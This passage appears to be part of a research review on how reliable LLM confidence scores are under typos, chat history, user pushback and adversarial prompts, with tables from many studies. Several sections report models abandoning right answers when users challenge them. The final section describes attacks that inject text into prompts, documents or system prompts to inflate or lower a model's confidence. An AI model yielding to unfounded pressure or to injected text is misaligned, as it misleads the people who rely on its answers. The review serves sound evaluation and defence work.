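Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*. They took 4,200 French multiple-choice questions from seven kinds of task and wrote a lightly and a heavily altered version of each. Some questions lost apostrophes, some lost accents, and some had letters replaced by their neighbours on a French keyboard. The heavy versions altered about 10% of words, or 5% when removing apostrophes, and the light versions altered half as many. Confidence was the model's probability for its chosen option, scaled so that the options' probabilities add up to 1.

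The team measured accuracy and ECE, along with two other measures of how good the probabilities are. The Brier score is the squared distance between the probabilities of all the options and the truth, and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) depends only on the probability of the correct option:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k}(p_{ik}-y_{ik})^2, \qquad \mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{i,\text{correct}}.$$

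Here $p_{ik}$ is the probability of option $k$ on question $i$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower is better for both the Brier score and NLL. A model that gives the correct option 0.7 and three others 0.1 each has a Brier score of 0.12 and an NLL of 0.36 on that question. If it gives a wrong option 0.94 and the other three, including the correct one, 0.02 each, the scores rise to 1.84 and 3.91. NLL has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average.

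| Model | Accuracy (%) | Change in mean confidence (points) | ECE (%) | Brier | NLL | Confident errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.96 → 72.17 | −1.03 | 4.67 → 5.61 | 0.370 → 0.388 | 0.654 → 0.681 | 7.74 → 7.95 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.39 → 77.08 | −1.46 | 6.49 → 6.02 | 0.314 → 0.323 | 0.571 → 0.589 | 8.07 → 7.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.65 → 79.97 | −1.41 | 3.77 → 4.57 | 0.276 → 0.289 | 0.506 → 0.529 | 2.80 → 2.47 |
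| Gemma-3-4B | 62.41 → 61.07 | −1.10 | 23.95 → 24.19 | 0.597 → 0.608 | 1.123 → 1.130 | 24.55 → 23.33 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.86 → 74.70 | −0.81 | 16.41 → 16.76 | 0.394 → 0.407 | 0.789 → 0.806 | 17.68 → 18.04 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.66 → 78.04 | −0.49 | 16.44 → 16.63 | 0.368 → 0.379 | 0.873 → 0.897 | 16.64 → 16.88 |

*Original questions → heavily altered versions, from Yu and colleagues. Confident errors are wrong answers with confidence of at least 0.8, as a share of all questions.*

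Heavy alteration lowered the six models' accuracy by 0.63 to 1.79 percentage points. Of the three kinds of alteration, keyboard typos lowered it most, by 0.89 to 4.02 points. The Brier score and NLL rose slightly in all six models. For Qwen3-8B, for example, the geometric mean of the probability on the correct option fell from about 0.52 to 0.51. After correction for the number of comparisons, the increases in Brier score and NLL were statistically significant for the three Qwen models but for none of the Gemma models.

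Brier score and NLL can rise without calibration getting worse. If a model makes more mistakes and lowers its confidence to match, it stays calibrated, but both measures rise because its probabilities are less informative. This seems to explain much of the rise here. Mean confidence fell in every model by about as much as accuracy did, and no change in ECE was significant.

Whether each model was initially overconfident or underconfident mostly explains the small changes in ECE. Qwen3-8B was overconfident, and its confidence fell less than its accuracy, so its ECE rose. Qwen3-14B was also overconfident, but its confidence fell slightly more than its accuracy, so its ECE improved. Qwen3-32B was underconfident and became more so.

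An average can hide changes at particular confidence levels. When Qwen3-14B had a confidence between 0.4 and 0.5, it was right on 51% of the original questions and 34% of the heavily altered ones, with mean confidence near 46% in both cases. At confidence above 0.8, the relationship between confidence and accuracy hardly changed. The rate of confident errors was also nearly constant. Both results are reassuring for a chatbot that accepts only high-confidence answers.

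Yu and colleagues didn't measure ranking, but their results suggest it suffered little. When the wording was heavily altered, between 63% and 94% of the answers that went from right to wrong came from the quarter in which the model's top two options had been closest, so the model was already unsure about most of them. If a low-confidence correct answer becomes a low-confidence wrong one, the ranking may even improve.

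The Gemma models were badly calibrated even on questions without typos. Yu and colleagues corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides each option's log-score by a constant $T$ before converting the scores into probabilities. A value above 1 reduces confidence without changing which option comes first. They fitted $T$ on separate, unaltered questions, and it worked on altered ones too. Typos had added only 0.19 points to Gemma-3-27B's ECE on heavily altered questions, which temperature scaling cut from 16.63% to 3.10%.

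Running the questions through a spelling checker first recovered between 0.21 and 0.92 points of accuracy on the heavily altered versions. The checker also introduced errors. For Qwen3-8B, it corrected 83 answers but made 52 correct ones wrong. This test probably overstates how well the checker works, because the rules for accepting its keyboard corrections matched the rules used to create the typos.

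Within each model family, larger models lost less accuracy, but their probabilities weren't always more stable. Qwen3-32B lost about half as much accuracy as Qwen3-14B, yet its negative log-likelihood (NLL) rose more. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), which also simulates slips on real keyboard layouts, found that performance dropped noticeably for both small and large models. Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't help.

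The effect of much heavier noise on calibration is less certain. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of decision models, added typos to 20% of the characters in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The smallest model, Tev1-0.8B, changed 17% of its answers, and its accuracy fell by 10 points. Its calibration error rose by 0.030, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.09, so the true effect could be zero or three times as large. Larger models changed between 5.0% and 8.3% of their answers.

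### Slang, swapped words and heavier noise

Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) measured ranking directly in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*. They mainly studied quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. They altered TriviaQA questions in 15 ways, including typos, slang such as "lol", swapped and repeated words, random capitals, emojis and words in other languages. They made either 4 or 16 edits to each question.

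Their uncertainty score was the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, averaged over the answer. At step $t$ it is

$$H_t = -\sum_{k} p_t(k)\log p_t(k),$$

where $k$ runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 when the model is sure of the next token and grows as it spreads its probability more widely. Unlike semantic entropy, it doesn't group answers by meaning.

| Model (unquantised) | Accuracy at 0, 4 and 16 edits | AUROC at 0, 4 and 16 edits |
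|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.338, 0.192, 0.078 | 0.683, 0.636, 0.578 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.549, 0.384, 0.189 | 0.722, 0.689, 0.608 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.691, 0.519, 0.283 | 0.715, 0.691, 0.640 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.728, 0.706, 0.503 | 0.503, 0.557, 0.595 |

*Averages over the 15 kinds of change, from Ayadi and colleagues.*

In the three smaller models, ranking got steadily worse as the number of edits grew, but accuracy fell much faster. Four edits lowered Llama-3-8B's AUROC by only 0.024 but its accuracy by 17 percentage points. Suppose that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and that the threshold accepts 70% of right answers. About 20% of the accepted answers are then wrong on clean questions and about 36% after four edits. If the AUROC had stayed at 0.715, the figure after four edits would still be 34%, so nearly all of the extra risk comes from the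 additional wrong answers rather than from worse ranking.

The 70-billion-parameter model's AUROC rose with more noise, which seems to contradict this pattern. But on clean questions its entropy already ranked answers no better than chance, so noise had no ranking ability to reduce. Noise may have caused obvious failures that are easier to detect, though Ayadi and colleagues don't explain the result. An AUROC of 0.595 is still poor, and it's no reason to think that typos make scores more reliable.

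Moderate quantisation did not make the problem worse. Several versions of Llama-3-8B with 4-bit weights ranked answers better than the 16-bit original on altered questions, at similar accuracy. The paper shows the separate effects of slang, swaps, repetition and capitals only in a plot, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed to the averages. Four emojis and four words translated into other languages are very different changes, so their average may not describe either well.

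### How ranking can hold while single scores move

Work on paraphrases had already shown that a ranking can be stable even when the scores for individual questions are not. Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, tested eight open models from the Falcon and Mistral families. They generated ten paraphrases of each question or factual statement and kept only those that a separate language-inference model classified as equivalent to the original, which left about eight per original on average.

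They measured ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which tracks the share of accepted items that are right as the threshold is lowered to accept more. AUPRC varied by 5 to 10 points across ten sets of paraphrases, which they considered stable. For individual facts, however, the confidence of a classifier trained on activations sometimes had a standard deviation of up to 0.5 across wordings. On a scale from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 would result if about half the wordings got a confidence near 0 and the other half near 1.

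These findings are compatible because the original wording is as arbitrary as any paraphrase. If confidence depends partly on incidental details of phrasing, the score for the original question already contains that noise, and a paraphrase replaces it with a similar amount of different noise. Some right answers move up the ranking and others move down, so the overall ranking stays about as good as before. These shifts average out only across many questions, so the wording can still distort the score for someone who asks just one.

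Translation was a harder test. The classifiers were trained only on English statements, but they reached AUPRC values of 0.73 to 0.91 in French and 0.61 to 0.91 in Polish, where guessing would give 0.5. Stated confidence and the probability of answering "yes" did no better than chance for the Mistral models. These models are now old, and newer ones may handle both languages better.

The results on typos are consistent with one another, given the amount of noise. Bakman and colleagues found that one or two random character edits had little effect. Ayadi and colleagues, also using Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, found that four edits lowered AUROC by 0.024. If the loss is proportional to the number of edits, one edit would lower AUROC by about 0.006, which is too little to detect reliably with 1,000 questions. The increases in Brier score and NLL in the French benchmark are also compatible with this,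 because small shifts in probability can change those measures without changing the order of the answers.

The main gap is the narrow range of scores tested. The French benchmark used option probabilities, and Ayadi and colleagues used token entropy. For agreement among samples, the evidence on typos comes mostly from the one or two edits in the Bakman study, which doesn't show whether the score is as reliable when a message is full of errors. Some people do write such messages, and they can make models less accurate. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) put a typo in every second, third or fourth word of legal questions, and all three models it tested did worse, by differing amounts.

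### When a typo changes the question

The French results apply to typos that a reader could correct, because Yu and colleagues took care to exclude the rest. They left numbers unchanged and rejected any keyboard slip that produced another common word. They also did not alter "d'eux" ("of them"), which becomes "deux" ("two") without its apostrophe. Two language models then screened every altered question, and human annotators checked a sample.

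Real users have no such protection from typos that change the meaning of a prompt. One letter separates the painters Manet and Monet. Leaving the decimal point out of "1.5 mg" makes the dose ten times as large. Two single-letter edits turn cycloserine, an antibiotic for tuberculosis, into cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system.

A query about "Mnet" could refer to Monet or Manet, so the model's uncertainty should rise. The heavier edits by Ayadi and colleagues probably include similar cases, since 16 random changes to a short question can easily make the name in it unrecognizable. Part of the loss in accuracy may therefore come from questions that nobody could have answered.

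A typo that produces a valid but unintended word is harder to catch. If someone means Manet but types "Monet", a confident answer about Monet may be correct for the text the model received. An uncertainty score can help only if something else in the query conflicts with the mistake, such as a reference to *Olympia*, which Manet painted. Similarly, a model ought to be less certain if someone asks about treating tuberculosis with cyclosporine when they mean cycloserine. There seems to be no published test of whether uncertainty scores rise for mistyped drug names or doses, although these are among the typos most likely to hurt someone.

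## Does earlier conversation make the scores less reliable?

Earlier conversation can make uncertainty scores much less reliable, depending on what it contains. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia. If the chat so far has been about Finnish composers, that history is neutral. If the user has already mentioned that the capital is an inland city, the history is informative, and the model's confidence in the right answer should rise. If the chatbot has answered "Canberra" and the user replies "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney", the user is pressing the model to change its answer.

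Bakman and colleagues tested only neutral chat history, which barely affected how well most scores ranked answers. Two 2026 studies tested informative history and user pressure, and both found badly miscalibrated confidence.

### Hints that arrive one turn at a time

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, had models play guessing games. In the dataset 20Q, the model learns the answers to yes-or-no questions about a secret thing, such as whether it is larger than a book. In GUESS, the secret is a city and the questions are open. In one GUESS conversation, the clues are that the city is inland, tropical and in Southeast Asia, and the expected answer is Bogor in Indonesia. Chiang Mai and Vientiane also fit, so 90% confidence in any of the three would be far too high, even if the guess were right. Two other datasets, GRACE and TrickMe,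 use quiz questions whose clues get easier as they go on.

To build the guessing games, the team had one language model supply clues and another guess. They kept only the conversations that ended with a correct guess and in which no other candidate fitted all the clues. They then replayed these conversations to four open models, Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. Each model made a guess after every clue, and the team computed several confidence scores for that guess. One was self-consistency, the share of sampled answers that match the guess. Another was P(Sufficient), which the team devised. They asked the model whether the clues so far were enough to establish that the guess was the only right answer, and used the probability of "yes" as the score.

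The team measured calibration with a variant of ECE called InfoECE. Ordinary ECE groups answers by confidence, whereas InfoECE groups them by how much of the conversation the model has seen. Turn $i$ of a conversation with $L$ turns has information level $i/L$. With $B$ groups of turns at similar levels,

$$\mathrm{InfoECE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|,$$

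where $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ are the accuracy and mean confidence in group $b$. Overconfidence in one conversation can cancel underconfidence in another at the same level, so InfoECE can hide errors. A high value is therefore stronger evidence of bad calibration than a low value is of good calibration.

The other measure, Kendall's $\tau$, tracks whether confidence rises as the clues accumulate. It compares every pair of turns in a conversation:

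$$\tau = \frac{N_{\text{rising}} - N_{\text{falling}}}{L(L-1)/2}.$$

If confidence over four turns is 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, it rises in five of the six pairs of turns and falls in one, so $\tau = (5 - 1)/6 \approx 0.67$. $\tau$ is 1 if confidence rises at every turn and 0 if it has no overall trend. Neither measure shows whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, because $\tau$ ignores correctness and InfoECE uses only group averages.

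| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 67.8 (−0.06) | 59.6 (0.18) | 58.1 (0.61) | 47.9 (0.68) |
| P(True) | 69.0 (0.42) | 67.8 (0.41) | 46.7 (0.47) | 42.1 (0.69) |
| Self-consistency | 18.1 (0.37) | 33.0 (0.29) | 45.4 (0.14) | 45.7 (0.29) |
| P(Sufficient) | 41.1 (0.39) | 13.1 (0.48) | 36.6 (0.55) | 45.9 (0.67) |

*InfoECE on 20Q in percentage points, with Kendall's $\tau$ in brackets, from Zhang and colleagues.*

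Most of these values are very poor. Llama-3.1-8B guessed right on only 25% of the 20Q turns, so an InfoECE of 67.8 means its stated confidence averaged above 90%. Self-consistency was much better calibrated for this model and usually did best on the quiz questions. P(Sufficient) did best for Llama-3.1-70B on the guessing games, with an InfoECE of 5.3 on GUESS, compared with 80.0 for P(True). But no score had an InfoECE below 42 for Qwen2.5-72B on 20Q.

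An appendix to the paper lists P(Sufficient) results for the two Llama models that are almost the opposite of the main results, with an InfoECE on 20Q of 7.0 for the smaller model and 40.3 for the larger one. The model labels in the appendix may be swapped, because the larger model's average P(Sufficient) confidence on 20Q (34.8%) was close to its accuracy (33.9%), which fits the main results much better.

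Low values of $\tau$ are less clearly a fault, because the model's guess can change from turn to turn. A model that switches from a popular guess to a less obvious one may be right to have less confidence in the new guess. When the team instead measured confidence in the correct answer at every turn, $\tau$ rose from 0.39 to 0.84 for P(Sufficient) on Llama-3.1-8B. So the models were using the clues to some extent, even though their confidence was far too high.

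### Replacing a hint with an empty turn

Confidence could rise because of the hints or just because the chat is getting longer. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues replaced a hint with a placebo, a question and answer that provide no useful information. For a city, one placebo is the question of whether people live there, answered yes. Confidence should rise after a useful hint and stay about the same after a placebo.

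The team made 40 comparisons, one for each combination of four models, five scores and the two guessing games. Real hints changed average confidence significantly in 27 of them, and placebos did so in 18. At the 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about two significant placebo effects, so empty turns clearly change these scores.

P(True) was especially unreliable on GUESS. Llama-3.1-8B's average rose from 73.6% to 83.3% after a real hint and to 85.4% after a placebo. Qwen2.5-72B's rose from 52.0% to 66.6% after a placebo. Conversation length can't fully explain these increases, because on 20Q a placebo lowered Qwen2.5-7B's P(True) by 12.9 points. Self-consistency usually changed less, but for Qwen2.5-7B on 20Q it rose more after a placebo (5.8 points) than after a real hint (3.0 points).

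P(Sufficient) separated hints from placebos most clearly. For Llama-3.1-70B on GUESS, it rose from 14.3% to 27.6% after a hint and fell to 3.0% after a placebo. The team sees this drop as a strength of the method because it shows that the score doesn't just grow with the number of turns. An unwarranted drop is probably safer than an unwarranted rise, but it is still an error, because a placebo, such as the fact that a city has inhabitants, doesn't make a guess less likely to be right.

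The format of the history also affected confidence, even when the information was much the same. Replacing the conversation with a short summary of all the clues changed accuracy by less than a point on average, but lowered P(Sufficient) for Qwen2.5-7B on 20Q from 63.1% to 13.2%.

### When the user pushes back

Models often change their answers when a user challenges them. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), Laban and colleagues found in an earlier experiment that models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when asked "are you sure?", and their accuracy fell by 17% on average. An uncertainty score could limit the harm if it rose whenever the new answer was worse.

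Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, tested whether this happens in three small open models, using three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, SciQ, which covers science, and NQ, which contains questions people typed into Google). The model answered in a few words, and a simulated user replied with one of eight challenges. Some were mild, such as "That doesn't sound right to me", while others claimed that most people would disagree or called the answer stupid. Only one suggested a different answer.

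The team's measure, ECE@T, is ordinary ECE computed only on the answers given at turn $T$. The simulated user kept pushing for up to five turns but stopped once the model changed its answer. Later turns therefore include only conversations in which the model had not yet changed its answer, so the second turn is the best one to compare with the first.

A single challenge made the scores much less reliable. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ECE of sequence likelihood (the exponential of the length-normalised log-probability) rose from 6.43% to 26.41% on TriviaQA and from 7.32% to 21.56% on SciQ. The model became overconfident, and many more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In 23.7% of the conversations where confidence rose, a right answer had become wrong, so higher confidence after a challenge doesn't show that a right answer has stayed right.

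| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 6.43 → 26.41 | 24.10 → 33.38 | 10.20 → 15.46 |
| Sequence likelihood, rescaled | 12.93 → 26.44 | 17.22 → 28.89 | 9.31 → 9.99 |
| Self-consistency | 19.77 → 28.10 | 15.04 → 25.51 | 30.71 → 36.22 |
| Verbalised confidence | 21.96 → 41.72 | 43.58 → 58.23 | 26.41 → 30.92 |
| P(True) | 22.87 → 32.47 | 31.38 → 38.27 | 25.72 → 27.40 |

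*ECE (%) on TriviaQA before and after one challenge, from Zhang and colleagues. The rescaled version fits a curve to labelled examples.*

Every score in the table got worse for every model. The average rise across all three datasets was about 10 points for Llama and Qwen but only 3 for Gemma, so results for one model don't carry over to another. Gemma may have changed fewer answers under pressure, which would have kept its accuracy closer to its confidence.

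Self-consistency was the most stable score for Llama. Its ECE rose by about 2 points on average over the three datasets, compared with about 15 each for sequence likelihood and verbalised confidence. Consistency-based scores had a similar advantage under the confidence-boosting prompt. But self-consistency started from a high ECE, and on TriviaQA it ended slightly worse than sequence likelihood.

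A further experiment by the same team suggests that Llama's ECE rises mainly because the conversation affects the likelihood scores, although more wrong answers could also raise ECE on their own. The team took the answers from later turns and computed their likelihood given only the original question. The answers were just as often wrong, but Llama's ECE at the second turn fell to 8.13%, close to the 7.56% at the first turn.

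This suggests that the scores could be improved by letting the model answer with the full conversation in its context, then scoring that answer against the original question alone. The method needs only token probabilities, but it would not help every model equally. Qwen's ECE at the second turn was still 24.65% with this method, because Qwen was badly calibrated from the start. The method also wouldn't suit questions that depend on earlier turns, such as "And what about the other one?"

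### Does pressure damage the ranking too?

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) measured calibration and ranking for Qwen2.5-7B on 195 TriviaQA questions. When the user disputed the model's first answer and proposed a plausible wrong one, accuracy fell from about 59% to 44%.

| Score | AUROC | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.852 → 0.862 | 22.0 → 20.3 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.564 → 0.729 | 49.7 → 37.5 |
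| Sequence likelihood | 0.852 → 0.630 | 23.0 → 41.1 |
| Classifier on activations | 0.848 → 0.649 | 11.8 → 26.0 |

*Before and after the user proposed a wrong answer, from Tran.*

Sequence likelihood lost most of its ability to rank answers. The fall of 0.22 is far larger than the sampling error, which is about 0.04 with this many questions. The classifier, which Tran had trained on first-turn answers and left unchanged, did almost as badly.

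P(True) stayed reliable because it dropped by an average of 0.85 when the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Verbalised confidence ranked answers better after the challenge and had a lower ECE, but its average was still about 0.3 below accuracy.

These results don't establish that self-checking methods withstand pressure. With the same model and dataset, Zhang and colleagues found that one challenge raised the ECE of P(True) by 7 points and that of verbalised confidence by 15. The two studies used different challenges and scoring prompts, so it is hard to say which of these explains the different results. Tran's test also covers only one model and one kind of pressure.

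In Tran's other experiments, even mild prompting from the user often turned right answers wrong. When the user called the answer wrong but offered no alternative, 71 of 200 answers went from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. When the user calmly stated a wrong answer without disputing the model's, 77 went from right to wrong. But when the user supplied the correct answer, 65 went from wrong to right and only 15 from right to wrong. A model that never changed its answer would avoid the new errors but would also miss those corrections.

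*Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) describes tests on three open models in which false context turned right answers into wrong ones while measured uncertainty stayed low. This suggests that false information in the input can produce false confidence even when the user doesn't insist on it.

### Training a score on conversations

Zhang and colleagues propose a fix called MTCal, which leaves the language model unchanged but replaces the model's own confidence with the output of a small neural network. The network takes the activations of the model's last layer, averaged over the input tokens, and returns one number.

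It differs from an ordinary classifier on activations in its training target. At each turn $t$, the team sorts the answers into bins by sequence likelihood and calculates the accuracy $a_{t,k}$ in each bin $k$. The network then learns to predict the accuracy of the bin that an answer falls into. For an output $c$, the loss is $(c - a_{t,k})^2$, averaged first over the turns of each conversation and then over all conversations. If answers with a likelihood of around 0.85 are right 84% of the time at the first turn but only 55% of the time after a challenge, the network learns to return about 0.84 in the first case and about 0.55 in the second.

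On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, this cut second-turn ECE to 2.31%. Across the nine combinations of model and dataset, second-turn ECE ranged from 2.29% to 9.15% and was highest for Gemma on TriviaQA.

Computing the targets separately for each turn was essential. A version that computed them from the pooled answers of all turns had an ECE of 6.60% at the first turn and 21.29% at the second, but 8.36% over all turns together. Underconfidence at one turn can cancel overconfidence at another, so a single ECE for a whole conversation can hide poor calibration at individual turns.

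In one case study, the model correctly named Henry IV as the first monarch of the House of Lancaster, with a confidence of 0.65. Its confidence rose to 0.69 and then 0.75 as it kept that answer through two challenges, then fell to 0.44 when it switched to Henry of Grosmont. Confidence was right to fall when the answer became wrong, but a score of 0.44 would trigger a warning only if the threshold were higher than that.

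Like other internal-state methods, MTCal needs access to the model's activations. It also needs labelled conversations. For each dataset, the team used 800 questions to train the network and 200 to choose its best version, and simulated up to five turns per question. GPT-3.5-turbo labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer.

A network trained on TriviaQA worked nearly as well on SciQ and NQ, so MTCal may not need new labels for every topic. However, the simulated user drew on the same eight challenges in training and testing, including "That is a stupid response!" The network learned how often those challenges lead to wrong answers, and it may do worse with real users, who argue in many other ways, such as politely citing a fake source.

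It is also unclear how well MTCal ranks answers, because the team didn't report AUROC. They did report the Brier score, which here is the mean squared error of the confidence. For Llama on TriviaQA, MTCal scored 20.01%, compared with 22.17% for sequence likelihood. Always returning 0.5 would score 25%, so MTCal's confidence carries some information about individual answers. But its improvement over sequence likelihood is much smaller than the fall in ECE suggests.

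The same team uses MTCal's output to steer the model's answers, in a method called ConfChat. At each step, it takes the five most probable next tokens and gives each token $y$ the score

$$s(y) = \lambda\, p(y) + (1-\lambda)\, c(y),$$

where $p(y)$ is the model's probability, $c(y)$ is MTCal's confidence and $\lambda$ is 0.4. From the second turn on, ConfChat also scores tokens as if the model had seen only the original question, and adds the two scores when a token appears in both lists. The model can still change its mind, but its first answer has an advantage.

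ConfChat raised accuracy by 1.3% on average at the first turn and kept it fairly stable under repeated challenges, but it slows generation because it must estimate confidence for five candidates at every step. The test also favours models that stick to their answers, since seven of the eight challenges contain no information about the answer, and the eighth suggests an alternative that was always wrong on SciQ and probably mostly wrong elsewhere. A fair trial of ConfChat would include users who are right, as in Tran's corrections.

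### How far neutral history is harmless

The evidence so far supports the claim that chat history is harmless when that history is neutral, mainly because Bakman and colleagues found that three earlier exchanges left most rankings intact. It is less clear whether neutral history also leaves calibration intact. In the guessing games, placebo turns with no useful information moved average confidence by as much as 21 points. Those turns were about the secret object, though, so unrelated small talk may well have less effect.

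Evidence from newer models is limited. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 to elaborate on their answers over several turns, without agreeing or disagreeing with them. The models' stated confidence hardly changed on factual questions, but Claude's fell from about 87% to 78% on open-ended ones.

The study used only 15 questions per model in these conversations, and its calibration figures are hard to believe. When Harshavardhan asked Gemini the same questions again in separate chats, ECE fell from 0.327 to 0.005 by the second attempt, although separate chats can't influence one another. Stated confidence on factual questions is plausibly stable, but the study can't show that calibration is stable too.

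Repeating a question is riskier than chatting about something else, even if the user applies no pressure. When Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again and to change its answer only if it was sure it had been wrong, accuracy fell from 59.5% to 57%, while average sequence likelihood rose by 0.14. The answer was already in the conversation, so the model could repeat it with high probability whether or not it was true. Likelihood rose by the same amount when the user just agreed with the model. P(True) barely changed in either case, and verbalised confidence fell by 0.10.

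Models also tend to be overconfident in their own earlier answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six open models were up to 26% more confident in an answer marked as their own than in the same answer marked as the user's. Presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking the model for its confidence improved calibration by up to 26%, without retraining. A chatbot that scores its answers inside a conversation is exposed to this bias because the chat format labels each earlier answer as the model's own.

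## How do adversarial prompts distort uncertainty scores?

Adversarial text is text chosen to change a model's answer or its uncertainty score. It can make a model confident in a wrong answer, lower its confidence in a right one, or change the answer while confidence stays high. In tests on older models, researchers mostly tried to lower stated confidence, which was fairly hard to do without asking for it outright. More worryingly, in tests on 2026 models, adding one sentence that claimed certainty got almost every manipulated answer past a threshold.

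### What an attacker may want, and where the text goes in

An attacker who wants people to believe a false answer needs the model to express high confidence in it, so that the answer passes the threshold and nobody checks it. The confidence-boosting prompt in the Bakman study had this aim. Other attackers want to lower the model's confidence in correct answers. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, imagine a lawyer who uses a model to find relevant past cases and examines only those it selects with high confidence. If an opponent alters the case files so that the model's confidence falls below the threshold, the lawyer may miss cases that the model had identified correctly. An attacker may also want a particular wrong answer, such as a fraudulent message classified as genuine, and care about the uncertainty score only because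 it might raise an alarm.

Queries often include text that the user didn't write, such as an email, a web page or a database entry, and an attacker can use that text to distort the model's confidence. Users have little reason to do this themselves, since they could just ask the model for a different number. The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, applies to every conversation, so changing it affects all users. Developers also put examples of good answers in prompts, and they may copy one from a collection that an attacker has altered. Zeng, Jin and colleagues showed in *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) that tampering during training can also distort confidence, even when the model's top answer stays the same.

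### Typos and word changes chosen to lower confidence

Obadinma and Zhu studied verbalised confidence in Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, and ran some checks on the larger Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. They used 200 questions from each of three datasets. MedMCQA contains medical entrance exam questions, TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions, and StrategyQA contains true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning.

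They asked for confidence in four ways. In the direct method, the model gives only an answer and a percentage. With chain-of-thought, it reasons first and then gives both. With repeated chain-of-thought, it does this three times, and the final confidence is the average of the three. In the multi-step method, the model states a confidence for each step of its reasoning, and the final score is the geometric mean of all $n$ values, including the one for the answer:

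$$c = (c_1 c_2 \cdots c_n)^{1/n}.$$

Two steps with 90% and 70% confidence, followed by an answer with 85%, give a score of about 81%. A single doubtful step lowers the score, and multi-step confidence did start much lower than the others on two of the three datasets.

One group of attacks edited text already in the prompt. Some edits introduced typos by dropping letters, swapping them or replacing them with letters from neighbouring keys. Others replaced words with synonyms, deleted words or swapped adjacent ones. Obadinma and Zhu tried many edits on each question and kept those that lowered the stated confidence. They rejected any version that an automatic measure rated less than 80% similar to the original.

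| Model | Method | Average confidence before (%) | Queries with lower confidence (%) | Average drop on those queries (points) | Right answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | direct | 88 | 22.5 | 19.7 | 66 of 88 |
| Llama-3-8B | chain-of-thought | 89 | 23.0 | 20.9 | 50 of 51 |
| Llama-3-8B | multi-step | 58 | 21.5 | 19.0 | 19 of 109 |
| Llama-3-8B | repeated | 87 | 62.0 | 11.8 | 33 of 55 |
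| GPT-3.5 | direct | 94 | 18.5 | 9.7 | 74 of 119 |
| GPT-3.5 | chain-of-thought | 97 | 33.0 | 5.6 | 56 of 132 |
| GPT-3.5 | multi-step | 63 | 69.0 | 18.8 | 72 of 124 |
| GPT-3.5 | repeated | 97 | 50.5 | 4.4 | 55 of 136 |

*Selected typos in MedMCQA questions, from Obadinma and Zhu. The counts in the last column are worked out from the paper's percentages, given 200 questions.*

Over all queries, these typos lowered GPT-3.5's average confidence by about 2 points with the direct method and 13 with the multi-step method. Multi-step confidence was usually the easiest to lower, although typos affected few of Llama-3-8B's multi-step scores. With repeated chain-of-thought, confidence instead fell slightly on many queries. Chance may explain part of this. The average over three sampled answers rarely comes out exactly the same twice, so a search that keeps the lowest of many averages will find a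 drop even if the typos have no effect.

Word changes did slightly more damage than typos in some settings and less in others. Word changes lowered confidence by an average of 7.6 points across both models, all three datasets and all four methods. They lowered GPT-4o's confidence on about 60% of queries with the multi-step method, 58% with repeated chain-of-thought, 40% with the direct method and 29% with chain-of-thought. On those queries, its confidence fell by an average of about 18 points with the multi-step method and 8 to 13 with the others. About a quarter of GPT-4o's correct answers changed under each method.

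These experiments partly fill a gap in the Bakman study, which compared random typos with a selected prompt. Typos chosen for their effect can clearly do harm. The results aren't directly comparable, though, because Bakman and colleagues changed only one or two characters, while each of up to 25 attempts here could alter about a tenth of the characters in a question. An automatic similarity score may also miss a change in meaning, such as the deletion of "pregnant" from a long medical question, so some of the changed answers may be reasonable.

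### Confidence that stays high while answers go wrong

Average confidence can drop only slightly even when an attack makes many answers wrong. In the table, GPT-3.5 first answered 119 of 200 questions correctly when asked directly. Typos meant to lower its confidence changed 74 of those answers, leaving 45 correct. They also changed 63 of the 81 wrong answers. Even if all 63 became correct, which is very unlikely, accuracy would be only 54%, while average confidence was still about 92%.

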